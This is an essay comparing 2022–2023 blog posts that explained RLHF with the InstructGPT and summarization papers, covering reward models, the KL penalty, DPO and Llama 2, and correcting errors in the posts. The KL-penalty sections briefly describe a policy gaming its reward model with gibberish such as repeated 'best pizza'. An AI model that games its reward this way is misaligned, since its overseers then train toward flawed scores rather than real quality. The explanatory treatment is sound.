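# The RLHF explainer posts of 2022–2023: what they taught and what they left out

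## What RLHF is and which posts explained it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two or more answers to the same question and say which is better. A second model learns from those choices to score any answer, and the language model then trains further to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and over the following year a handful of blog posts explained it to readers who had not seen the research papers. Lecturers then used some of those posts in their courses.

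### One question through the whole pipeline

RLHF starts with a pretrained language model. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and pretraining teaches it to predict the next token from the ones before it, using a very large collection of text. Such a model won't necessarily answer a prompt like "How do I make pizza?" Chip Huyen's May 2023 post uses nearly the same prompt and lists three valid continuations: extra context ("for a family of six"), further questions about ingredients and time, or an actual recipe. In *The Full Story of Large Language Models and RLHF*, Marco Ramponi (2023) notes that a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may respond with a question about the capital of Italy, perhaps because it learned the pattern from quizzes on the internet.

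The obvious remedy would be to train on a measure of answer quality, but nobody knows how to write one. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a Hugging Face post by Nathan Lambert and three co-authors, starts from this problem. A story should be creative and a code snippet should run, but a loss function (the number that training tries to reduce) that captures such qualities seems out of reach. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE only compare a text with a reference text by simple rules. People, however, can usually tell which of two pizza recipes they would rather follow. Learning from human judgements is much older than ChatGPT. The post's reading list goes back to 2008, and in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between pairs of behaviors.

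In the recipe that OpenAI made standard, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before any of this. A labeler (a person paid to write or compare answers) gets a prompt such as "How do I make pizza?" and writes a good reply, with steps like making the dough and letting it rise. The model then trains on thousands of these pairs, predicting the next token as it did in pretraining, but only the reply's tokens count towards the loss. Afterwards it tends to answer the question, where earlier it might have continued the question. Huyen reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that all the posts draw on, used around 13,000 pairs from 40 labelers.

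Huyen points out that written recipes show the model what a plausible reply looks like, but not how good or bad any given reply is. So the SFT model now writes several replies to the pizza question. One leaves out the yeast, another is correct but runs to nine paragraphs, and a third is short and usable. A labeler ranks them. Ranking works better than grading because different labelers rarely give the same reply consistent marks, but they find it much easier to say which of two replies is better. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine replies per prompt, and a ranking of four yields six pairs. The reward model trains on these pairs, called comparison data, until the preferred reply tends to get the higher number. It can then score a pizza recipe that no labeler has seen.

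In the last stage, the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. An action here is picking the next token. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It receives the pizza question and writes a reply, which the reward model scores. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy's parameters so that replies that scored better than expected become more likely. PPO keeps each change small because large ones can destabilize the training. The process repeats for tens of thousands of prompts. Labelers don't have to judge these replies as the policy writes them, because the reward model scores them instead.

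That substitution is risky. The reward model has seen only a sliver of all possible replies, and it will sometimes give a terrible one a very high score by mistake. Hugging Face's writers warn that the policy can end up producing gibberish that fools it. The usual guard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the form Huyen gives, the quantity that PPO tries to raise is

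score − β × log(probability of the reply under the policy ÷ probability of the reply under the SFT model)

where β sets how much the penalty weighs. Some invented numbers make it concrete. Suppose a sound pizza recipe scores 2.0, the policy is 20 times as likely to write it as the SFT model was, and β is 0.1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the deduction is 0.3 and 1.7 remains. Now suppose the words "best pizza" repeated fifty times score 4.0 by mistake, but the policy would have to become some ten trillion times likelier than the SFT model to write them. The logarithm is about 30, the deduction is 3.0, and only 1.0 remains. The recipe wins, although the reward model liked it less.

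Huyen estimates that pretraining took 98% of the compute and data resources for InstructGPT, and suggests thinking of SFT and RLHF as unlocking abilities the pretrained model already has.

### An announcement without figures

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Explainers appeared within a week, including *How does ChatGPT work?* (2022), dated 6 December, from Clarifai, a company that sells AI software. Ramponi cites an estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, so the audience for an explanation was large and mostly new to the subject.

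OpenAI had published little for that audience. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2022) covered the training in two paragraphs, a version of the InstructGPT paper's diagram and a few lines on the starting model, which came from the GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with model-written suggestions to help them. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, had trainers rank alternative replies, and ran PPO, repeating the process several times. It did not say how many trainers took part, how many conversations or comparisons they produced, or how large the models were. It mentioned over-optimization only in passing, in a list of limitations. For the rest, it referred readers to InstructGPT, saying the methods were the same, with "slight differences in the data collection setup".

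So the people who wrote about ChatGPT's training described InstructGPT's. Ramponi says this in his first post, AssemblyAI's *How ChatGPT actually works*, noting before the details that they come from the InstructGPT paper because exact figures for ChatGPT were not public. This was reasonable, and OpenAI had more or less invited it, but he still mixes up the two models. Just below the note, he says ChatGPT's labelers wrote replies to a list of prompts, some of them sampled from customers of OpenAI's API. That is InstructGPT's procedure; the new data for ChatGPT consisted of whole conversations. He also guesses that the starting model was text-davinci-003, though OpenAI had named only the series, and then finds it interesting that the developers "therefore" built a chatbot on a model for code. In his follow-up of May 2023, he describes InstructGPT's 40 or so labelers as ChatGPT's.

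Huyen is more careful and attributes her figures to InstructGPT by name, though she too draws her overview as the phases of ChatGPT's development. Sebastian Raschka writes in *LLM Training* that the InstructGPT process is widely believed to be the approach behind ChatGPT, and the public evidence supported little more than that. Any dataset size these posts give for ChatGPT is best read as a figure for InstructGPT or a guess.

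### The posts

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download, dates its RLHF post to 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release, and followed it with a public lecture on 13 December. Lambert, Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla open by asking ChatGPT to explain RLHF, decide that it does surprisingly well but leaves gaps, and set out to fill them. They don't say who the post is for, but the likely reader has trained a model before, since they use "cross entropy" in the second paragraph without explaining it and, instead of explaining PPO, say there are "tons of guides on how it works".

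The text has also changed since 2022. The acknowledgments credit Robert Kirk with fixing factual errors about specific implementations and Igor Kotenkov with spotting a technical error in the KL-penalty term, in both the diagram and the description. The reading list includes the Llama 2 paper, which Meta released in July 2023. Somebody who learned the KL penalty from the first version may have learned it wrong, so a student who quotes the post should note the date of the copy.

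Ramponi's first post came out on 23 December 2022, according to AssemblyAI, a company that sells speech-recognition software through an API. He wrote it for people who had used ChatGPT and wondered how it works, and he explains next-word prediction from scratch with the example "The cat sat on the". By the PPO section he is discussing value functions and bandit environments, and many of those readers will have stopped reading. The follow-up of 3 May 2023 assumes no technical background and spends more than half its length on language models in general before reaching RLHF.

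His third piece, *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works (And How Things May Go Wrong)* (Ramponi, 2023), is dated 3 April 2023 but discusses LIMA, a model that Meta researchers described in May 2023. Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, dates the article 3 August 2023, which fits the contents much better.

Huyen published her post on 2 May 2023, one day before Ramponi's second piece. She assumes no specialized knowledge of language processing or reinforcement learning, and she puts the math for each phase in a separate block so that beginners can skip it and engineers can go straight to it. Her post is the longest of the four main ones and the only one to write out every term of the objective that PPO maximizes.

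Raschka's article appeared in his newsletter, *Ahead of AI*, in the second half of 2023, but the exact date is uncertain. He calls Llama 2 recent, and the newest paper he discusses dates from October 2023. However, he said he would keep updating the section on alternatives to RLHF, so the October paper may be a later addition. He writes for people who already follow his articles on language models and want a reference. He declares the details of PPO out of scope and refers readers to four research papers.

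| Post | Date | Author and affiliation | Reader | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 December 2022, later corrected | Lambert, Castricato, von Werra, Havrilla; on the company's blog | not stated; in effect, people with machine-learning experience | about 21,700 |
| AssemblyAI | 23 December 2022 | Ramponi; on the company's blog | curious ChatGPT users | about 21,900 |
| Huyen | 2 May 2023 | Huyen; own site, no employer named | no specialized knowledge needed | about 29,700 |
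| Raschka | second half of 2023, updates planned | Raschka; own newsletter, no employer named | followers of his articles on language models | about 20,400 |

Cameron Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF* places the method in a longer history of language models, and the technology blog TechTalks also published an explainer. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs, published *Understanding Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, the first part of a review of OpenAI's papers on the subject.

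### Why these four, and what their authors had at stake

The main reason to treat Hugging Face's and Huyen's posts as central is that course materials seem to draw on them. Diyi Yang's Stanford course slides, *Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Lambert's Hugging Face post. Justin Cho's course notes, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2023), begin with the same cartoon monster that Huyen uses, and their sentence on why next-word prediction is so powerful closely resembles hers. These similarities only suggest that Cho drew on her post, since the cartoon was widespread online by then. There is no comparable evidence of reuse for AssemblyAI's and Raschka's posts. They are included because AssemblyAI's is an early attempt to infer how ChatGPT worked from the InstructGPT paper, and Raschka's shows what an explainer looked like once Llama 2 and several alternatives to PPO had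 come out.

There is little good data on how many people read these posts. Hugging Face showed 40 upvotes for its post on 20 June 2024, 228 by 15 April 2025 and 416 by 15 June 2026. Only some readers click the upvote button, so 40 upvotes after eighteen months is a poor measure of the readership of a post that was already in course slides. Of the three AssemblyAI posts, Ramponi's first explains ChatGPT most directly but drew the least attention on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Plushcap records 4 points for it there, against 108 for the May follow-up and 95 for the August post.

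Hugging Face had the most to gain, because the people explaining RLHF were also building the tools for it. Its post recommends three open-source libraries, and the first is TRL, described as a tool for fine-tuning models "in the Hugging Face ecosystem" with PPO. Von Werra created TRL and works at the company as an engineer, according to O'Reilly's *Leandro von Werra*. The second library, TRLX, is an expanded copy of TRL from a group called CarperAI. Castricato's profile on Hugging Face shows him active in that group's repositories, which suggests a tie but doesn't prove one. None of this makes the explanation wrong. The post also recommends a third library, and it acknowledges that RLHF has clear limitations and that other algorithms might beat PPO. Lambert has since written a textbook on RLHF, which Manning's *Nathan Lambert* lists with a date of July 2026. The online edition, the RLHF Book's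 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one component of post-training, the larger set of steps that now follows pretraining.

The others have less at stake. AssemblyAI sells speech recognition and gains visitors whether or not RLHF impresses them, and Ramponi is rather sceptical of it. Raschka calls his newsletter a passion project and asks readers who want to support it to buy his books. Huyen's post promotes nothing except the discussions of it on LinkedIn and Twitter, which it links to.

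## Reading the three-step diagram

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper shows RLHF as three numbered panels side by side: supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO. The ChatGPT announcement reused the layout later in 2022. Most of the explainer posts also divide the process into three steps, but the steps differ between posts. "Step 2" is supervised fine-tuning in one post and the reward model in another.

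### Where the three steps came from

The figure descends from a project on summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with a model they had already fine-tuned on summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Their three steps came after this fine-tuning. They asked people to pick the better summary in each pair, trained a reward model on the choices, and trained the policy against the reward model with PPO. They describe these as "three steps that can be repeated iteratively", and the current policy supplied some of the summaries people compared.

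*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) kept three steps but grouped the work differently from the earlier diagram. Supervised fine-tuning, previously the starting point, became step 1. Step 2 combined collecting comparisons and training the reward model, which had been separate steps. PPO remained step 3. Four people (Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Paul Christiano) worked on both papers, so this was largely a team revising its own figure.

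InstructGPT had a good reason to give the writing of example replies its own panel. Reddit users had already written the summaries for free, but nobody had written good replies to the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI, so labelers had to write thousands of them. The drawback is that the three panels no longer match the part that repeats. All three of the 2020 steps can repeat, but in InstructGPT only steps 2 and 3 can, and the panels don't show this without the accompanying text.

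Raschka credits the summarization paper with the three-step procedure that InstructGPT later used. He's right about the procedure, though the two papers number its steps differently.

### Which three?

| Source | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | collecting comparisons | reward model | PPO |
| Ouyang and colleagues | supervised fine-tuning | comparisons and reward model | PPO |
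| Hugging Face | pretraining | comparisons and reward model | reinforcement learning |
| AssemblyAI, first post | supervised fine-tuning | comparisons and reward model | PPO |
| Huyen | pretraining | supervised fine-tuning | RLHF (reward model, then PPO) |
| Raschka, whole pipeline | pretraining | supervised fine-tuning | alignment |
| Raschka, RLHF only | supervised fine-tuning | comparisons and reward model | PPO |

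Hugging Face's writers leave supervised fine-tuning off their list because they consider further training of the starting model optional. They also say that RLHF should start from a model that responds well to diverse instructions, which is roughly what supervised fine-tuning is for. A student who has read only this post will expect step 1 in the InstructGPT paper to be pretraining.

Huyen's third phase contains both the reward model and PPO, numbered 3.1 and 3.2, so she has four stages in all. She also reproduces OpenAI's diagram, where her phase 2 is step 1. Raschka's article also has two lists of steps that don't match. The first covers the whole pipeline, and the second breaks down the alignment stage but starts again with supervised fine-tuning. He does warn the reader about the overlap.

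The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy avoided most of this by listing four stages in *State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023), a talk at a Microsoft conference that May: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modeling and reinforcement learning. Each stage produces one model, and he notes on his slide that the last stage starts from the SFT model and uses the reward model. This is probably the easiest breakdown to teach from. It still presents the process as a straight line, however. Karpathy told the audience that the stages "follow each other serially", after cautioning that the recipe was very new and still changing.

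Huyen also illustrates her three phases with the popular Shoggoth meme, which draws a language model as a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction with a smiley face attached. In her version, the monster is the pretrained model, because its training data included clickbait, propaganda and conspiracy theories. Supervised fine-tuning makes it "somewhat socially acceptable", and RLHF adds the smiley face that makes it fit for customers.

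The picture is a good reminder of the order and proportion of the training stages. Pretraining makes up most of the creature, and the face is small. Huyen's 98% figure for pretraining and her idea that later training unlocks existing abilities presumably come from *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing InstructGPT.

PPO changes the parameters of the language model itself, whereas the Shoggoth meme shows RLHF as a separate mask placed over the model. The meme also hints that something hostile survives intact behind the mask, which no diagram of a training pipeline can establish. The meme leaves out the labelers, the comparisons and the reward model, so a student who remembers only the Shoggoth hasn't learned how RLHF produces the friendly behavior.

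### Repetition

The InstructGPT paper describes a loop that its diagram doesn't show. Steps 2 and 3 "can be iterated continuously". Labelers compare answers from the current best policy, their choices become training data for a new reward model, and PPO uses that reward model to train a new policy. Repeating the steps helps because the policy drifts towards answers unlike any that the old reward model was trained on.

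It is less clear how much OpenAI repeated the steps in practice. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparison data came from supervised models, with only some from models trained by PPO. Stiennon and colleagues say they didn't follow their three steps exactly. They sent labelers a large batch of comparisons, retrained on everything collected so far, and sent another batch, changing the procedure as the project went on. Drawing the steps as a circle would therefore also misrepresent the work, though less than drawing them as a straight line does.

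OpenAI reports performing "several iterations of this process" for ChatGPT, but doesn't say how many or whether every one included new comparisons. To collect comparisons, it took existing conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled alternatives and had trainers rank them. This required a working chatbot, which could have been the SFT model in the first round.

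InstructGPT began with another loop that no version of the diagram shows. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers wrote the first prompts. OpenAI trained early models on some of the labelers' demonstrations and put those models on its Playground, a web page for trying them out. People using the Playground then supplied most of the prompts for the final datasets. Supervised fine-tuning must therefore have happened at least twice, first to make the early models and later to train on answers to the prompts collected through them.

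Of the four main posts, only AssemblyAI's first, by Ramponi, properly restores InstructGPT's loop. Ramponi closely follows the paper in saying that steps 2 and 3 can repeat continuously, but he leaves out its next sentence, about where most of the data came from. He adds that step 1 "takes place only once", which fits the loop but not the history of the prompts.

The Hugging Face post mentions repetition as an option and credits Anthropic's version of it, Iterated Online RLHF. It rightly says that a reward model and a policy that change together are hard to study. But its claim that collecting the data for this only works for dialogue agents with an engaged user base is too strong. Stiennon's team had paid labelers and Reddit posts but no user base, and it still included summaries from the current policy in its comparisons.

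Huyen doesn't mention repeating steps. Raschka calls PPO "the final stage" when he explains InstructGPT and mentions repeated rounds only when he discusses Llama 2.

### The frozen model and the people behind the labels

OpenAI's panels leave out the frozen copy of the SFT model that the KL penalty compares with the policy. Hugging Face's diagram includes it, but the writers add a note warning that the drawing is misleading. Only the policy answers the prompt, although the drawing seems to show both models doing so. The frozen model receives the policy's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write it. The note is easy to skip, and the drawing makes little sense without it.

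Because the Hugging Face post leaves supervised fine-tuning out of its list of steps, it calls the frozen model used for the KL penalty the "initial pretrained model". In both OpenAI papers, the frozen model is the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. A student who combines the post's text with OpenAI's panels could easily compare the policy with the wrong model. Ramponi and Huyen both identify the frozen model as the SFT model. Raschka mentions the KL penalty only in his reading list, so his readers may not learn that a frozen copy exists.

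The panels also show a labeler, with no information about who that is. Ouyang and colleagues chose their 40 labelers with a screening test. They say their procedure fits GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labelers and the researchers, rather than to human values in general. OpenAI's January post also lists the customers who sent the prompts and the company's usage policies as influences.

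In the summarization project, the human feedback largely reflected the researchers' own judgment. Labelers in earlier work had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so Stiennon and colleagues decided for themselves what made a summary good and trained the labelers to agree. The labelers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

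OpenAI has some evidence that people other than the original 40 labelers also preferred InstructGPT. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred its answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate. But they came from the same kinds of labeling services, so their preferences are weak evidence of what the general public would prefer. Of the explainer posts, Hugging Face's opens with the loosest wording, presenting RLHF as a start on aligning models with "complex human values". Ramponi writes that the reward model will strongly reflect the chosen labelers and the guidelines they agreed to follow, which is much closer to the papers.

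### The model in the first box

In his AssemblyAI post, Ramponi first says that ChatGPT is based on the original GPT-3, but later guesses that it started from text-davinci-003.

The guess is wrong because text-davinci-003 wasn't a pretrained model. Scale AI, which supplied the human feedback, reports in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* that OpenAI trained it with PPO against a reward model. Ramponi therefore puts a model that had already been through RLHF at the start of the diagram's pipeline.

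His description of the starting model as a "code model" better fits code-davinci-002. Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, a forum answer that repeats OpenAI's list, gives code-davinci-002 as the base model of the series. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on it, then improved on that with text-davinci-003. This makes code-davinci-002 a more plausible starting point for ChatGPT, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't name it.

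Ramponi also calls ChatGPT the first production use of RLHF. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its API after more than a year in beta. It called this the first time its alignment research had gone into a product.

A footnote in the same announcement, however, says the deployed models used a "slightly different training method" from the published one. Scale AI describes text-davinci-002 as the product of supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations and highly rated model answers, and doesn't mention PPO. If RLHF has to include a reward model and PPO, the January models may not count. But text-davinci-003 does, and The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Jan Leike of OpenAI discussing its limitations on 28 November, two days before ChatGPT came out. Ramponi's claim is wrong under either definition, by ten months if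 the January models count and by two days if they don't.

Hugging Face's writers make a mistake about the first box too. They say OpenAI used a smaller version of GPT-3 for InstructGPT, but a few paragraphs later they give the size of OpenAI's language model as 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's full size. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so the first statement is true of only two of the three.

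### Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 chat model is a useful test of the diagram because Raschka compares the two directly. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, as in InstructGPT. Llama 2 then uses two reward models instead of one, for helpfulness and safety, and the training reward draws on both. Labelers apparently saw two answers at a time instead of four to nine. They also rated how much better the preferred answer was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better".

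The loop that OpenAI's panels leave out is central to Llama 2. Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and updated the reward models as new errors appeared. Most of the early work used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the model trains on the best one. Meta added PPO only later.

A reader commenting under Raschka's article, citing correspondence with the Llama 2 team, says that Meta generated all the answers first, ranked them, and then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked ones. If that's right, the diagram needs an arrow from the reward model back to the supervised panel, where the language model now writes the demonstrations that labelers used to write.

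Meta's results support keeping PPO at the end, since the fifth version did better with it than without it. They don't show that rejection sampling was necessary. Testing that would require a model trained with PPO alone, a comparison Raschka says he would like to see.

### Direct preference optimization and later recipes

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, omits more of the diagram. It trains the language model directly on comparison data, without a separate reward model or PPO.

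This is possible because of a fact about the PPO stage. For any given reward model, one can write down the policy that best balances the score against the KL penalty. With that ideal policy, the score of an answer equals

β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the reference model)

plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that amount, so it cancels when a labeler compares them. The expression can then take the place of the reward model's score, and the loss that would have trained the reward model trains the language model instead.

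For example, let β be 0.1, and suppose the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the pizza recipe that a labeler preferred, but only half as likely to write the one the labeler rejected. The expression gives 0.30 for the first recipe and −0.07 for the second. The loss converts the gap of 0.37 into a predicted chance of about 59% that the labeler prefers the first recipe. Since the labeler did prefer it, training raises that chance by making the first recipe more likely relative to the second.

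DPO keeps the comparisons from step 2 of OpenAI's diagram but drops the reward model and all of step 3. It also keeps the frozen reference model, which the diagram never showed, so someone who learned RLHF from the diagram alone would have trouble following DPO.

Raschka reports that DPO was more efficient than PPO and that its answers often won in comparisons, but those results came from the inventors' own benchmarks. In 2023, he reasonably thought it was too early to judge the alternatives, because no model on the scale of Llama 2 had yet been trained without RLHF.

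Raschka also describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which keeps the reward model but has a language model make the comparisons instead of a human labeler. Human evaluators chose the resulting model over an RLHF model about half the time. He notes that such preference tests only partly capture safety and truthfulness.

Later open recipes combine old and new parts. For Tülu 3, released in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI ran supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. Its Olmo 3 models of 2025 follow the same order. As in the 2022 diagram and Huyen's phases, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning come first, followed by training on comparison data and then reinforcement learning. But Tülu 3's final step rewards correct answers, while InstructGPT's reward came from a model trained on its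 labelers' preferences.

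## Checking how a post explains the reward model

InstructGPT's reward model takes a prompt and a single answer, and returns one number. A post can misstate the model's inputs, the meaning of the number, the amount of training data or the model's accuracy. Each of the four main posts gets at least one of these wrong.

### From a ranking to a score

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers at once because this produces comparisons faster than showing two at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K × (K − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Huyen and Raschka both write out all six pairs for a ranking of four, which is a clear way to teach the conversion. Labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7, but as Huyen points out, only the rankings were used to train the reward model.

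The 6 and the 36 are maximums, because OpenAI encouraged labelers to declare a tie when two answers seemed equally good, and it dropped the tied pairs. The pairs from one ranking also overlap a lot, since a labeler who ranks nine answers hasn't made 36 separate judgments. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them as unrelated examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which also took less compute because the model scored each answer only once.

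The posts also leave out what OpenAI told labelers to look for. For the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it reversed the order. AssemblyAI's post introduces RLHF as a way to minimize harmful, untruthful or biased outputs, but doesn't mention that labelers put helpfulness first when they compared outputs for training.

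The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The usual layer produces a number for every token in the vocabulary, often around 50,000, and these numbers become the probabilities for the next token. The replacement layer produces a single score for the whole answer. Raschka explains this swap better than the other posts. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues started the new layer with random weights, so the scores meant nothing until training began.

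Huyen says that starting from the SFT model seems to work best, and that the reward model should be at least as powerful as the model it scores. InstructGPT doesn't support either claim very well. Its main text describes starting from the SFT model, but its appendix says the final reward model began as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, and that starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. That one reward model scored the answers of every InstructGPT model, including the one with 175 billion parameters. Larger reward models were less stable in training and needed far more compute, and the small one led to equally strong policies in preliminary experiments. Hugging Face's post reports the mismatch in size, but offers much the same intuition as Huyen without noting that OpenAI's model sizes are evidence against it.

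### The loss, worked through

Suppose a labeler preferred the short pizza recipe to the nine-paragraph one, and the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The loss for this pair is

−log σ(s_w − s_l)

where s_w is the winner's score, s_l is the loser's, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gap here is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. With the scores the other way round, the gap is −1.5, σ gives 0.18, and the loss is about 1.70. Training changes the model's parameters to bring the loss down, and it pushes on the gap about four and a half times as hard in the second case.

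The formula comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The slides for *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's course call this model the backbone of reward modeling. Each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of beating another item is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the score, the recipes have strengths of 7.39 and 1.65, and the short one wins with probability 7.39 ÷ 9.04, or 0.82 again. So σ of the gap is the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first answer. The loss is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the labeler's choice.

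Huyen plots this loss, which helps readers who aren't used to logarithms. She describes the objective as maximizing the difference between the two scores, which is right for a single pair but not when labelers disagree. If 84 out of 100 labelers would choose the short recipe, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(0.84 ÷ 0.16), or about 1.66. A wider gap would increase the total loss on the 16 dissenting choices by more than it reduced the total loss on the other 84.

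Adding 10 to both scores gives the recipes 12.0 and 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. The comparisons therefore give no reason to prefer one pair of scores over the other. The scores show which of two answers is better, but not whether either is good, so two poisonous recipes could also score 12.0 and 10.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a proof that the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores therefore can't be compared across prompts either. A recipe that scores 3.0 isn't necessarily a better piece of writing than a poem that scores 1.0, because no labeler compared them.

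Before starting PPO, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI shifted all the reward model's scores by one constant so that the answers written by labelers averaged 0. This gives the scores a convenient zero point, but a single constant can't put the scores for thousands of different prompts on the same scale.

Several descriptions give the score more meaning than it has. AssemblyAI's post calls it "proportional to how desirable these outputs are for humans", which would make an answer scoring 4 twice as desirable as one scoring 2. Raschka writes that the logistic function converts the model's outputs to scores between 0 and 1. In the formula, the function is applied to the difference between two scores and gives a probability, while the scores themselves are unbounded. The RLHF Book's chapter on reward models first describes them as giving the probability that a text is "of high quality", then explains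 that only differences between scores matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states more directly that a single score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that an application that needs a probability, such as a safety filter, needs an extra calibration step.

Raschka is the only one of the four to cover Llama 2's version of the loss, which subtracts a margin from the gap. The margin is larger when the labeler called one answer significantly better. With a margin of 1, the recipes' gap of 1.5 counts as only 0.5 and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.47, so the reward model has to score clearly different answers further apart. He gets the direction of the effect right but places it in "the policy gradient update", which is part of PPO, while this loss trains only the reward model.

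### Elo ratings and models that rank

Hugging Face's post has no loss formula. In the method it suggests, people compare texts from two models, an Elo system (the rating system chess federations use) turns the results into a ranking, and the ranking is then "normalized into a scalar reward signal for training". A student who follows this account would calculate a rating for every answer and then train a model to predict the ratings.

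InstructGPT doesn't compute Elo ratings first. It puts the pairs straight into the loss, and the reward model learns to produce scores during training. The post is close mathematically, since Elo's formula for the chance of winning is Bradley–Terry on a different scale. But Elo suits players who have played many games. An InstructGPT answer was compared with at most eight others, all for the same prompt, so its Elo rating would have been very rough and not comparable with ratings from other prompts. Elo makes more sense for comparing whole models, and the post does mention Anthropic using it on successive versions of a policy. Lambert, the post's first author, has since changed the explanation. His chapter in the RLHF Book derives the loss from Bradley–Terry without using Elo, and calls Bradley–Terry the source of the "canonical implementation".

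AssemblyAI's mistake is easier to spot because the post contradicts itself. Ramponi first says that the reward model scores the SFT model's outputs, but a few lines later says that it receives several of them at once and "ranks them in order of preference". The first statement is correct. Several answers can be ranked by scoring each one and sorting the scores, but the reward model never needs to receive them together. The difference matters in the next stage, where the policy writes one answer to a prompt and there's nothing to rank it against. A student who learned the second version will have trouble seeing where PPO's reward comes from.

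### Where the 1.8 million pairs come from

Huyen says that InstructGPT's reward model used 50,000 prompts, which at 6 to 36 pairs each makes between 300,000 and 1.8 million training examples. Ouyang and colleagues give 33,000 training prompts. Their appendix has the exact counts, from which the possible numbers of pairs follow:

| Prompts | Number | Pairs at 4 answers each | Pairs at 9 answers each |
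|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 33,207 | 199,242 | 1,195,452 |
| Validation | 17,887 | 107,322 | 643,932 |
| Both | 51,094 | 306,564 | 1,839,384 |

Huyen's figures match the bottom row, so she almost certainly included the validation prompts, which OpenAI used to check the model, not to train it. She seems to have done the same with the written answers for supervised fine-tuning, since her 13,000 from labelers and 1,500 from customers match the training and validation sets combined (12,845 and 1,533). The correct range for the reward model is about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus ties.

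The mistake is small and doesn't affect her explanation of the method, but anyone using her numbers to plan a similar project would allow for about 50% more prompts than OpenAI trained on. The upper figure also makes the evidence seem richer than it was, because up to 36 of those examples come from one person's ranking of one set of answers.

AssemblyAI's figure of 30,000 to 40,000 prompts is right. The same post says the comparison dataset is about ten times the size of the one for supervised fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the InstructGPT paper. The reward model had 2.6 times as many training prompts as supervised fine-tuning and, before ties were removed, at least 15 times as many pairs. Ramponi may have misread a remark in the appendix that, within the comparison data, pairs outnumber prompts by an order of magnitude. Hugging Face gives "~50k labeled preference samples" as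 typical for RLHF without saying whether a sample is a prompt, a ranking or a pair, though a single InstructGPT prompt can yield as many as 36 pairs.

### Seven people in ten

Hugging Face and AssemblyAI both warn that labelers often disagree, but only Huyen gives a figure. She reports agreement of around 73%, which matches the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues measured. She then says this means that if ten people rank two answers, seven of them will have the same ranking, which doesn't follow.

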